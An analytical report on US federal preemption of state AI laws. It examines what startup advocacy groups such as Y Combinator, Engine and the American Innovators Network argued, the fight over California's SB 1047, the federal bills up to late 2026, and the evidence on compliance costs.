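# Do startups want federal preemption of state AI laws? Y Combinator, Engine, Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and the founders

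## Federal preemption and the groups that speak for startups

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law on the same subject, so that the state can no longer enforce its own rule. The US Constitution places federal law above state law, so Congress can write a clause into a statute naming the kinds of state law it overrides. Courts also sometimes find that a federal law preempts a conflicting state law when Congress included no such clause. Since 2025, Congress and the White House have been arguing over whether to preempt state laws on artificial intelligence. States have passed many of these laws, on subjects from companion chatbots to the safety plans of the largest AI laboratories, while Congress has passed no comparable statute.

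Critics of state AI laws call them a patchwork because a company selling nationwide must follow different laws in different states. They often add that startups suffer most, since a startup may have no lawyer on staff. Organisations that press this argument on lawmakers include the startup accelerator Y Combinator, the nonprofit Engine, the American Innovators Network, and the trade associations Chamber of Progress and NetChoice. It is harder to tell whether startups themselves want preemption, because investors and large technology companies back much of the advocacy.

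How much a law burdens a startup depends a great deal on whether the startup is a developer or a deployer. A developer trains an AI model or substantially modifies one. A deployer uses a model in a product or a decision. Many startups are only deployers, such as a five-person company that sells clinics a scheduling tool built on somebody else's model. If that company trains the model further on its own data (fine-tuning), it can also become a developer.

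### Four positions under one name

A group can oppose a particular state bill as badly drafted or aimed at the wrong companies while still thinking that states have every right to legislate. Wanting a national standard goes further, because it means wanting a single set of federal rules, though it leaves open whether states may add to them. A moratorium is a form of preemption that bars states from enforcing or passing AI laws for a set number of years, and Congress can impose one without enacting any federal AI rules. A group may also accept preemption only if federal rules replace the state ones.

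A group can oppose a state AI bill without wanting federal preemption. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights nonprofit, fought California's AB 412, a bill to make AI developers document the copyrighted works in their training data, and warned that it could crush startups. When the White House prepared an order later that year to punish states for their AI laws, the foundation opposed that too. So when a startup or lobbyist complains about one state bill, that is weak evidence that they want preemption.

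The consumer group Public Knowledge is an example of conditional support. It opposed a federal bill in June 2026 because the preemption clause reached too far, then came to support a successor introduced in July, in which the sponsors had limited preemption to the subjects the federal rules covered. This account comes from *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, published by the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, but the reason it gives for the change is specific enough to be informative. Public Knowledge was weighing what states would lose against what the federal government would put in its place.

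A national standard can set a federal floor, which leaves stronger state laws in force, or a ceiling, which states may not exceed. Companies would have a single set of rules only if the standard were a ceiling.

### What the federal government has tried

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and cut off some federal broadband money from states with AI laws that the administration considered "onerous", as Broadband Breakfast recounts in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome"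 national standard. Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, responded in June with a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have barred state laws on model development for three years.

An executive order is weaker than a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, has argued at each step that neither the president nor an agency can cancel a state law. *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*, from the Office of Sen. Chris Murphy, describes a bill by two Democratic senators to repeal the order so that states would not lose federal funds. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules implicitly preempt laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. Colorado had already replaced that act with a milder one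 in May, before any court ruled on the suits against the original.

### What the June 2026 draft would have overridden

The sponsors of the Great American AI Act draft defended it with the patchwork argument, but its text does less than that argument suggests. *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, would bar states from making, keeping or enforcing a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development means what a developer does before deployment: setting the goals of training, training or fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. Deployment means making the model available for use, for copying or for combination with other software.

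States would have kept their powers from that moment on. The draft exempts any law on the use, sale or distribution of AI products. It also exempts laws of general application, such as consumer-protection statutes, and existing common-law remedies in state courts. The bar would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed it.

The preemption clause covers developers of any size. Anyone who fine-tunes an existing model counts as the developer of the fine-tuned version, so a small company could have claimed the protection. But the main federal duties would have applied only to large developers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire a licensed outside auditor, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. A small developer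 below that threshold would have been freed from state rules on development and taken on few or no federal ones.

*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a document from Trahan's office that names several of the state rules at issue. They include California's AB 2013, which requires developers to post summaries of their training data, and part of California's SB 942, on marking AI-generated content. The document also lists the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois for frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and the Illinois measure added outside audits. Of these laws, AB 2013 matters most to a small developer because it has no size threshold.

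A startup that only deploys other companies' models would have gained next to nothing from the draft Great American AI Act. The law firm DLA Piper concluded in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that many state laws would remain unaffected, such as those on companion bots and commercial chatbots. Rep. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who joined in releasing the draft, nonetheless presented it as a solution to "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. That was a fair description for companies that build models, but companies that build products on those models could still have faced fifty different laws on the use of AI.

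Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued in a statement quoted by Roll Call that the draft turned a floor of state rules into a federal ceiling at a time when new harms appear faster than Congress acts. Bullock (2026), who wanted a federal law, considered the draft the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed in *Congress Should Do Something*, but still judged it net-negative as written because of its "sweeping" preemption.

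### Where matters stand in December 2026

The sponsors narrowed the clause within seven weeks. Their FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, would have stopped states from putting new obligations on AI developers in only three areas: risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. It kept state rules for deployers and users, along with protections for children. Rep. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) that the bill covered only the handful of companies with the most powerful models and "not the startups". Franklin meant this as reassurance, but it also implies that a startup had little to gain from the bill's preemption unless some state's rules in those three areas already applied to it.

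On 19 November Trahan published a revised version of the FRONTIER Act that moved further, to what she calls "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal one and leave more protective ones in force. Two other bills appeared in the following weeks. Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that none of the three would preempt stronger state laws, and calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan has said they are still talking.

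Some in Congress are still pursuing ceiling preemption. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let Washington block unsafe models. In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, described a fear among Democrats that Republicans would push through their own bill in the weeks between the November election and the new Congress. That window closes in January, when Democrats take over the House. Even bills with committee support have moved slowly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee by mid-September had reached the House floor.

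No federal statute now preempts state AI laws as a class, and the bills with the most momentum would leave the patchwork of state laws largely in place. If federal law sets only a minimum standard, a company that sells in every state still has to read the strictest state laws.

### Who the five groups are

Y Combinator invests in young companies and takes them through a programme lasting a few months. Its standard terms have been $125,000 for 7 per cent of the company, plus $375,000 that converts into shares later. The firm funds its own in-house policy team and, like other private investment firms, need not publish the names of the outside investors whose money it manages. It profits when its startups do well, so it has reason to care about their costs. But its stakes in several thousand companies are not evidence of what their founders think of a given bill, and some of those companies,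 such as Airbnb and DoorDash, grew large long ago.

Y Combinator is also a partner in the American Innovators Network, a lobbying coalition that started in April 2025. The other investor at the launch was Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, one of the largest venture capital firms. Three companies that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in, Anyscale, Exowatt and Sourcegraph, also joined at the start. In its founding statement, the network promised to speak for "Little Tech", a term some investors and lobbyists use for startups, in contrast to Big Tech. Axios reported that the network would register to lobby and work on both state and federal policy, and that its executive director would be Vanessa Day, a former adviser to the Republican House Speaker Paul Ryan.

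By April 2026 the American Innovators Network listed 31 partners. Three are investors or their programmes, including a16z and its accelerator, Speedrun. Most of the rest are young companies that are little known outside the industry, but a few are large. Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale AI for more than $14 billion in 2025, and investors valued Applied Intuition, which makes software for self-driving vehicles, at $15 billion the same year.

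The network has not disclosed its funding. It named partners in its launch statement but gave no sums and did not say whether the startups pay anything. Lobbying reports would show how much the network spends on lobbying, but not who funds it. The two investors plausibly supply most of the money, but the network has published nothing that would confirm this or rule it out.

Engine is a nonprofit that startup chief executives, early-stage investors and technology-policy specialists set up in 2011. It does research and lobbying for a network of startups around the country. It owns no shares in those companies, so it is more independent of investors than Y Combinator, but it still needs donors, and Google has been one of them. US law lets a nonprofit of this kind leave donors' names off the public copy of its tax return, so an outsider cannot readily work out what share of Engine's budget comes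 from any one company.

Chamber of Progress and NetChoice are trade associations that companies pay to join. Neither is a startup organisation, though either may be right about what a state law would cost a startup. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive, founded Chamber of Progress, which places itself on the centre-left. Its corporate partners have included Amazon, Apple and Google. It says that partners have no vote on or veto over its positions. That may well be true, but it still needs them to keep paying. NetChoice leans towards free markets and is best known for suing states over their internet laws. Its members include Amazon, Google and Meta. Both associations name their corporate backers but don't disclose how much each one pays.

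The American Innovators Network defines itself against Big Tech, but the two have been on the same side. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations*, which appears to date from the June 2025 fight over the moratorium, includes the network and Andreessen Horowitz alongside Google and Meta.

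## Do state laws for the largest AI developers reach startups? The dispute over SB 1047

A law covers the companies it puts duties on, but it can also affect companies that buy from them or compete with them. A safety law for the largest AI developers would not require the five-person company with the scheduling tool for clinics to write a safety plan. But it could still hurt that company if it led those developers to raise their prices or withhold a model.

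California's SB 1047 is a good test of the distinction because it would have covered very few companies, yet startup groups fought it hard. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat whose San Francisco district includes Y Combinator, introduced the bill in February 2024. It was meant to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

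### Which companies the bill covered

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a covered model as one whose training both took more than 10^26 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer) and used computing that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. A company that fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $10 million on that computing.

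Before training, the developer of a covered model would have had to write a safety protocol, secure the model against theft and be able to shut it down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent that. The bill also required yearly outside audits from 2026, and reports to the state attorney general within 72 hours of a safety incident. The maximum penalty for a first violation that caused harm would have been 10 per cent of what the developer had spent on computing to train the model, or at least $10 million for a model trained from scratch just above the threshold.

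These numbers changed during the year, so the letters for and against the bill addressed different texts. The version that the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in the spring had no cost condition. When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) took up the bill on 18 June, it had the $100 million condition, but the fine-tuning rule still had no dollar figure. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) shows that legislators amended the bill on 20 June, the day before Y Combinator published its letter. They amended it again on 3 July, and this was the current text when Engine and the software company Notion wrote in August. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, confirmed that the July text kept both conditions for newly trained models. The last amendments came on 19 and 22 August.

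### Y Combinator's letter

More than 140 founders signed the letter, according to Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), and Y Combinator presented it as the voice of Little Tech. Wiener replied on 1 July with an open letter to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). He complained that neither firm had sent him a detailed proposal for improving the bill, although he had approached Y Combinator in 2023, before introducing it.

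Y Combinator's main objection, according to the passage of the letter quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024), was that people who misuse an AI model should be held responsible for the harm, not the company that built it. Wiener replied that anyone harmed by an AI model could already sue its developer, large or small, under ordinary tort law. SB 1047 would add only a power for the attorney general to sue the largest developers, and only after a catastrophe.

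He understated how broad that power was. Until the August amendments, the attorney general could have sued over careless precautions before any harm occurred, according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024). Even the final text allowed penalties for a violation that injured a single person or created an imminent threat to public safety. Y Combinator's objection is a reasonable position on how the law should treat a company that spends $100 million on a model. But it gave smaller companies no reason to fear new lawsuits, because a startup below the thresholds had no duties to violate.

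Y Combinator wrongly claimed that under SB 1047 "AI software developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". The bill would have required developers to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that they were complying with it, but perjury in California requires a person to state something as true while knowing it to be false. A chief technology officer who mistakenly certified a model in good faith would have committed no crime, though one who hid a failed safety test might have. Brookings noted that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the provision, but also that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and win convictions even more rarely. Legislators later replaced the perjury clause with civil liability.

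Y Combinator also warned that courts could apply the bill to "even pedestrian software", and gave Google's search algorithm as an example. The bill's definition of artificial intelligence was broad, but as Wiener pointed out, a program also had to pass the computing and cost thresholds, and ordinary software falls far below them. If Google ever spent $100 million training a search model, the bill's duties would fall on Google.

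The letter predicted an exodus from California, on the grounds that companies elsewhere "will be free from this burden as written". Wiener replied that the bill, like the state's privacy law, applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. The final text's definition of a developer does not mention location. A laboratory that moved to Texas would have had all the same duties unless it also gave up its customers in California. The bill therefore did not create the legal incentive to leave that Y Combinator described, though founders might still have disliked the political climate enough to go.

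Its criticism of the 10^26 FLOP threshold was much better. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* summarised the argument that a fixed number may soon become arbitrary because the technology is still changing. Wiener said he could understand the concern, but defended the number as a clear way to exempt models that developers had already tested for highly hazardous capabilities, and noted that President Biden's executive order on AI used the same one. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection accepted that the threshold might one day miss a dangerous model trained with 10^25 FLOP or cover a harmless one trained with 10^26. The European Union had already set its own threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

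The objection that computing power is a poor guide to danger therefore still holds. But it is an odd one for a startup lobby to press, because legislators who accept it could reasonably conclude that they should regulate some smaller models too.

Y Combinator had a point about the bill's drafting on open-source AI. Anyone can download an open model and run a copy, so its developer cannot switch every copy off. Y Combinator called the shutdown requirement a potential "de facto ban" on such models. Wiener answered that the requirement had only ever applied to models in the developer's control, and that a recent amendment made this "crystal clear". But the June amendment limited the requirement to derivatives "controlled by a developer" and left the words "a covered model" without that limit. Brookings judged the text ambiguous, and legislators fixed it only in the final amendments. A founder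 could fairly have read the clause as a threat to open models on 21 June, but not by the time the bill reached the governor.

### Could startups lose without having any duties?

Engine's argument was stronger because it did not depend on the bill covering startups. Engine (2024) wrote to Wiener on 6 August, quoting his statement that the bill would apply only to "a very small handful" of developers and replying that this did not account for the bill's effect on incentives.

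According to this argument, the bill hurts startups that don't have to file anything with the state. It adds legal risk to training and releasing a large model, so some developers keep their models closed and others decide not to build models at all. Startups that fine-tune open models then have fewer good ones to start from and must pay for work they used to get free. Startups that buy access to closed models also suffer, because less competition between developers leads to higher prices and lower quality.

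Brookings, which was generally critical of the bill's opponents, accepted that a jury might find it careless under SB 1047 to release a dangerous model openly, because people can strip the safeguards from an open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. But it added that existing tort law might already lead to the same result, in which case the bill would have changed little. Supporters of the bill stressed in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that a developer could still open-source a covered model after testing it.

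It is unclear how much startups would have lost. In the summer of 2024 nobody had publicly released a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, so every open model that startups were using fell outside the bill. The risk concerned only the next generation of very large open models. Engine did not estimate how many developers of those models would hold back, or what the loss would cost a typical startup. It also complained that developers would have to certify safety before they had a model to test. By August this was overstated, because the bill required a safety protocol before training but an assessment of the model itself only afterwards.

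Ten days later Notion (2024) took the opposite view in a letter to the governor and legislative leaders. Notion makes productivity software on top of other companies' models, and its co-founder Simon Last wrote that the company "would not face any new burdens" and was "not concerned about indirect effects on our work". He thought the bill would help companies like his, because customers would lose trust in every product built on AI if a model caused a disaster, and companies that only build applications cannot make other companies' models safe.

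Last had argued much the same on 8 August in one of a pair of opposing newspaper opinion pieces. In the other, Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association countered that developers could not anticipate every misuse of a model, and that Californians would therefore lose access to useful tools. Last's letter still used the July text's standard of "reasonable assurance", which legislators replaced with "reasonable care" a few days later. The change made his case a little easier, because courts have long experience with the new standard.

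Notion is only one company, and not a typical startup. It had more than 100 million users by then, and its letter referred to the model developers it worked with as partners. Last's letter is good evidence that a deployer could consider the indirect effects and see no problem. But it does not refute Engine's argument, which applies best to small companies that fine-tune the best open model they can find, because they had more to lose if developers stopped releasing such models.

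The final text of SB 1047 would have voided any contract term that shifted a developer's liability under the bill to a customer in exchange for access to the model. Developers could still have passed costs on to startups by raising prices, but not by making them take on that legal risk.

In *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, Chamber of Progress argued that the bill discriminated directly against startups. It said that the bill put heavier duties on original models, which new companies build, than on derivatives, or modified versions of existing models, which large companies favour. But a startup that fine-tunes somebody else's model is making a derivative, so the lighter treatment would mostly have helped small companies. A startup building an original model for less than $100 million would also have had no duties under the bill. The association repeated the perjury argument and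 suggested that the bill violated the First Amendment by restricting code as a form of speech. It also quoted a requirement to rule out any "hazardous capability", but that wording came from an older version of the bill.

Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill would entrench large companies. Its partner Anjney Midha called it "blatant regulatory capture", because companies with large legal teams could shape the rules and absorb the costs. Wiener told Tech Brew (2024) that Meta and Google would hardly oppose a bill that favoured them. That is a fair reply to the suggestion that large companies wanted the bill, but it is weaker evidence on whether a new competitor that spent $100 million on a model would find the duties harder to meet than Google would.

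### What happens when computing gets cheaper

Engine also argued that the bill would eventually cover startups, because computing prices fall and a training run that only the largest companies can afford today may be within a startup's budget in a few years. This was a sound criticism of the spring version, which had no cost condition. According to Brookings, legislators added the condition for this reason.

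Suppose a training run of slightly more than 10^26 FLOP costs slightly more than $100 million today. It meets both of the bill's conditions, so the model is covered. If computing prices halved, a model trained with the same amount of computing would cost about $50 million and would not be covered. A developer would then have to use about 2 × 10^26 FLOP to reach $100 million, or about 10^27 if prices fell to a tenth of today's. Cheaper computing therefore lets a company train larger models without falling under the bill, which is the reverse of what Engine feared. Engine was right that inflation and computing prices would not move together, but the bill raised the dollar threshold with inflation, which would also have helped startups.

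Engine replied that regulators could move the threshold. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have reset the computing figure every year, and Engine worried about changes in either direction. Raising the figure could only have released developers from the bill. Lowering it could not have covered a company that trained a new model for less than $100 million, because the agency had no power over the $100 million condition. If the agency had cut the threshold to 10^25 FLOP, a training run of that size would have cost about $10 million at the prices in the example and would still have been exempt.

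The worry has more substance for fine-tuning. At the same prices, 3 × 10^25 FLOP costs $30 million, so a startup that spent $20 million fine-tuning a covered model would have fallen below the computing threshold. An agency that lowered that threshold to 10^25 could have brought the startup in. The June text posed a greater risk because it had no dollar condition for fine-tuning, so falling prices alone could have brought in companies with small budgets if they fine-tuned a covered model. The $10 million condition in the final text removed most of that risk. Engine's claim still has force for startups with tens of millions of dollars to spend on fine-tuning, and because a later legislature might lower the dollar figures. The Assembly committee had foreseen that legislators might want to do so if cheap models trained with 10^26 FLOP turned out to be dangerous.

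Engine, Chamber of Progress and NetChoice joined five other groups in asking for a veto after the August amendments. Their letter, NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), pointed out that large buyers of computing negotiate private discounts, which makes an "average market price" hard to establish. This would have been a nuisance for a developer spending close to $100 million, although the bill asked only for the developer's own reasonable assessment. A startup spending $2 million would not have needed to work out the price, because its spending was so far below $100 million.

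The groups' more basic objection was that the law should punish misuse and not regulate model development, especially when the harms were still "theoretical". Notion had already answered the point about misuse. Last argued that attacking a power grid is illegal with or without AI, but that societies still check gun buyers' backgrounds even though murder is a crime.

### The veto

Bloomberg's *Startups Get Their Own DC Advocate With Y Combinator’s Luther Lowe* (2024) describes how Lowe, the firm's head of public policy, gathered more than 100 founders at an event in July and circulated a memo in Sacramento on their complaints. The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August. At Lowe's urging, Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 26 September to request a veto, and Newsom vetoed the bill three days later. "I like to think we had a big impact on that,"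 Lowe told Bloomberg. He may be right, but the bill's other opponents included Nancy Pelosi and OpenAI's Sam Altman, and the public record doesn't show how much any one campaign influenced the veto.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. He did not mention startups. Regulating only the largest models, he wrote, could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller, more specialised ones might be just as dangerous. This partly resembles Y Combinator's complaint about an arbitrary threshold, but a law built on Newsom's reasoning could have covered many of the small companies that SB 1047 did not cover. He also left room for state regulation, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress failed to act.

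## The cost of many state laws, and what each group asks of Congress

A startup could read SB 1047, a single bill, and find that it was exempt. The patchwork argument is that the number of state laws can be a burden even if each one is reasonable by itself. Engine has made this argument at length and tried to quantify the burden.

### Engine's argument

Engine doesn't set the argument out formally, but it needs four premises:

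1. States' AI rules differ.
2. Each difference costs a company money.
3. Most of that cost is fixed, so a small company pays about as much as a large one and feels it more.
4. Only a national rule can remove the cost.

State AI laws differ. Engine, in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), reported that lawmakers in 45 states had introduced more than 1,500 AI bills in that year's sessions. Most bills fail, so the laws that passed are better evidence of the differences. At least a dozen of them cover chatbots. Washington's requires companion chatbots to identify themselves as non-human and respond to users who express thoughts of self-harm. Oregon's lets individuals sue. According to Engine, a Tennessee law makes it a felony to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support.

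State laws on automated decisions differ more in when they apply than in what they require. They commonly require companies to notify people, let them contest a decision and offer human review, according to *Congress, State Lawmakers Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026), a survey by the law firm Goodwin. But some cover a tool only if AI is a "substantial factor" in the decision, while Colorado's new law covers it if AI is more than a trivial factor. A company might owe the same notice in both places and still have to pay a lawyer to determine whether each law applies.

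Some observers think critics of state AI laws exaggerate the disorder they cause. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a think tank that wants states to keep their power to protect children, concluded in April that state AI regulation was not the "dire" patchwork the administration described. A Fortune commentary, *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026), argued that the leading states' rules increasingly work as national standards. That describes the safety laws for frontier models well, but the chatbot laws poorly.

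### Where the cost figures come from

Engine's per-state figures are about privacy laws. Its *Startups need a federal privacy framework that works for them* (2023) summarizes its research for a House subcommittee, which received it in February 2023. Individual startups reported spending $15,000 to $60,000 or more for each additional state, and $100,000 to $300,000 or more in total on privacy infrastructure and compliance. Engine put average resources at $55,000 a month for a venture-backed startup at the seed stage, when it has raised its first substantial outside money. At the top of the range, one more state would cost more than a month's resources.

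The research appears to rest on interviews. The Ford School of Public Policy's *State Data Privacy Laws* describes how a University of Michigan student interviewed people at startups for Engine between September 2022 and February 2023 about their legal, operational and technology costs. Engine's summary for Congress doesn't give the number of startups or explain how Engine chose them. Founders who struggled with compliance are probably more willing to discuss it with an advocacy group. The totals may also include security work that a careful company would have done anyway.

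In September 2025, witnesses at two House hearings on AI policy cited Engine's privacy research, according to Engine's *Startup News Digest 09/19/25* (2025). Privacy laws are a reasonable analogy for AI laws, but a company that handles customer data in every state may sell an AI tool that only two or three states regulate. Engine's 2025 and 2026 reviews of state AI legislation don't give a per-state cost for AI laws.

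Engine's *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* (2025) cites an official estimate for one set of AI rules. The California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's privacy law, finalised rules in September 2025 on automated decisions in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. According to Engine, the agency expected startups to pay "tens of thousands" in initial and ongoing costs, and economists criticised its figures as too low. The agency made this forecast before companies had to comply, while the privacy figures are what startups said they had spent.

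The California estimate is also a poor measure of what a patchwork costs. It covers the full cost of complying with one state's rules, which a company would have to pay even if no other state had any. If Congress copied California's rules into federal law and overrode all the others, a startup selling in California would still have to pay that cost. A moratorium would remove it, but would also remove the protections the rules provide.

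Many startups will also fall outside the California rules, which apply to businesses covered by the state's privacy law. That law generally covers a company only if it has more than about $26 million in yearly revenue, trades in the personal data of at least 100,000 Californians or households, or earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing such data. A startup with $55,000 a month is more likely to have to deal with the rules because a large customer must comply and wants its help.

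### A hiring tool in three states

Suppose a startup with customers in Illinois, New York and Texas sells software that scores recorded job interviews. Engine's 2024 post *State Policy Update* cites an Illinois law and a New York City law on hiring tools as examples of fragmentation. Both laws are in force, as is the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act.

Illinois requires employers to tell applicants before a recorded interview that AI may analyse it, explain in general terms how the AI works, and get their consent. New York City requires an independent bias audit of an AI hiring tool within the year before an employer uses it. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. Texas bans developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, but its law doesn't require private employers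 to audit their hiring tools or notify applicants.

If the startup began in Illinois, Engine's privacy figures would put the extra cost of adding New York and Texas at between $30,000 and $120,000, roughly what a seed-stage company spends in two weeks to two months. That estimate is almost certainly too high for Texas, where a company that doesn't intend to discriminate needs little beyond legal advice, but it could be about right for New York, because audits are expensive. The Illinois and New York City duties formally fall on employers, but a startup that can't give its customers an audit will struggle to sell to them in the city.

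Only part of this cost comes from the differences between the laws. Under a single national rule, the startup would need less legal advice and could use one notice and one consent procedure. But if that rule included New York City's audit, the startup would still have to pay for it, and its customers in Texas would need one too. Engine's 2024 post described the cost of preparing similar documents for several states as "marginal, but meaningful", which seems about right for this company. That description is much milder than the American Innovators Network's claim that a patchwork is a "complete barrier to entry for startups".

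The startup may face another set of rules in January 2027, when Colorado's replacement for its 2024 AI Act takes effect. So Engine's worry about the future is reasonable, even though the cost is modest now.

### Small companies and fixed costs

Engine is right that compliance costs weigh more on small companies. A $60,000 expense is about 9 per cent of the annual budget of a startup with $55,000 a month to spend, but only about 0.01 per cent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a bill on high-risk AI in 2025 because he said it would burden smaller firms that "lack large legal compliance departments".

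States can reduce the burden on startups without federal preemption by exempting small companies, and some have. Colorado's 2024 act exempted certain small businesses from some of its duties. Engine acknowledged this but thought most AI startups would still face many of the same requirements as large companies. An exemption also helps a startup less if its customers are large companies, because those customers are still covered and will want documents from the startup.

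States can also remove differences between their laws by copying one another, though this doesn't guarantee that the laws stay the same. New York amended its RAISE Act to align closely with California's SB 53 on frontier-model safety. Illinois adopted their approach in 2026 but added outside audits starting in 2028. Engine thinks this approach causes the same indirect harm to startups that it alleged over SB 1047, but a national law with the same content would cause that harm just as much.

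### The laws that cost startups money and the laws Congress would override

Most of the laws in Engine's two reviews govern how companies use AI. They cover hiring decisions, insurance claims, therapy, chatbots and deepfakes. But the Great American AI Act draft would have overridden only laws on developing models.

The draft would have saved the startup with the hiring tool almost nothing. The Illinois and New York City laws would have stayed in force because they regulate what employers do with such software. At most, the draft would have overridden the part of the Texas act about developing AI with intent to discriminate, which costs an honest company very little. Colorado's new act, the California privacy agency's rules and most of the chatbot laws would also have stayed in force.

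The draft would have done more for startups that train or fine-tune models. These startups face laws such as California's training-data law, AB 2013, and the more alarming Tennessee law. Engine reports that the Tennessee law backs the felony with a right to sue for $150,000 in damages, and that courts can order a company to shut down or retrain its model. Because the law bans training a model for certain purposes, it looks like a law on development, so the June draft would probably have overridden it. The narrower FRONTIER Act, which replaced the draft in July, would not have.

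So Engine's premises support a national rule on the use of AI much better than they support the draft. A founder who wants relief from the laws on hiring or chatbots would need Congress to go further than the draft's sponsors proposed and override state law in areas where states have long protected consumers and workers.

### The campaign against the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train models. It required safety plans and incident reports, and it forbade developers to release a model if their own tests showed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

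The American Innovators Network campaigned against New York's RAISE Act. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* (October 2025) found that the network had signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in New York that year. One contract included "grassroots mobilization" through petitions and social media. Since the start of June, the network had also spent more than $100,000 on digital ads against RAISE and other New York bills. Almost $60,000 of that went on Google ads about RAISE, which appeared more than six million times. Some of its Facebook ads portrayed the bill as bad for startups and gave readers a form letter to send to Governor Kathy Hochul.

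Engine, Chamber of Progress and NetChoice wrote to Hochul asking her to veto the bill. Engine's *Startup News Digest 08/15/25* (2025) describes its request, which relied on the argument about open models that it had made against SB 1047. Alex Bores, the Assembly member who sponsored the bill, complained to Transformer that venture capital groups in California had declined to propose detailed edits and then spent money to defeat it. Wiener had made much the same complaint about SB 1047.

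Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after getting changes that brought it close to California's SB 53, whose main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The groups had wanted a veto, but the changes made the law milder. It is hard to know how much their campaign contributed, since people close to the negotiations already expected Hochul to seek changes, and California had just enacted a law she could use as a model.

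In the *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, Vanessa Day, director of the American Innovators Network, praised amendments that "recognize the unique needs of Little Tech" but remained concerned that the law added to a patchwork "for small developers to navigate". That concern is weak for this law, because a small developer has very little to navigate once it has checked that it is below the thresholds.

### What the groups have asked Congress to do

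Engine wants preemption, but it was slow to say so plainly. In May 2025, when a House committee advanced the ten-year moratorium, Engine's *Congress advances sweeping tax bills touching on R&D, AI, and more* described the measure as a way to prevent "a costly patchwork" but did not expressly ask Congress to pass it. By August, Engine was asking for "a uniform national standard for AI". On 16 September, it sent a House Judiciary subcommittee a letter that it summarized as being about the costs startups bear when they face several sets of rules on the same issue. The chair, Rep. Darrell Issa, submitted the letter for the record of the 18 September hearing, which was published as the House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2026).

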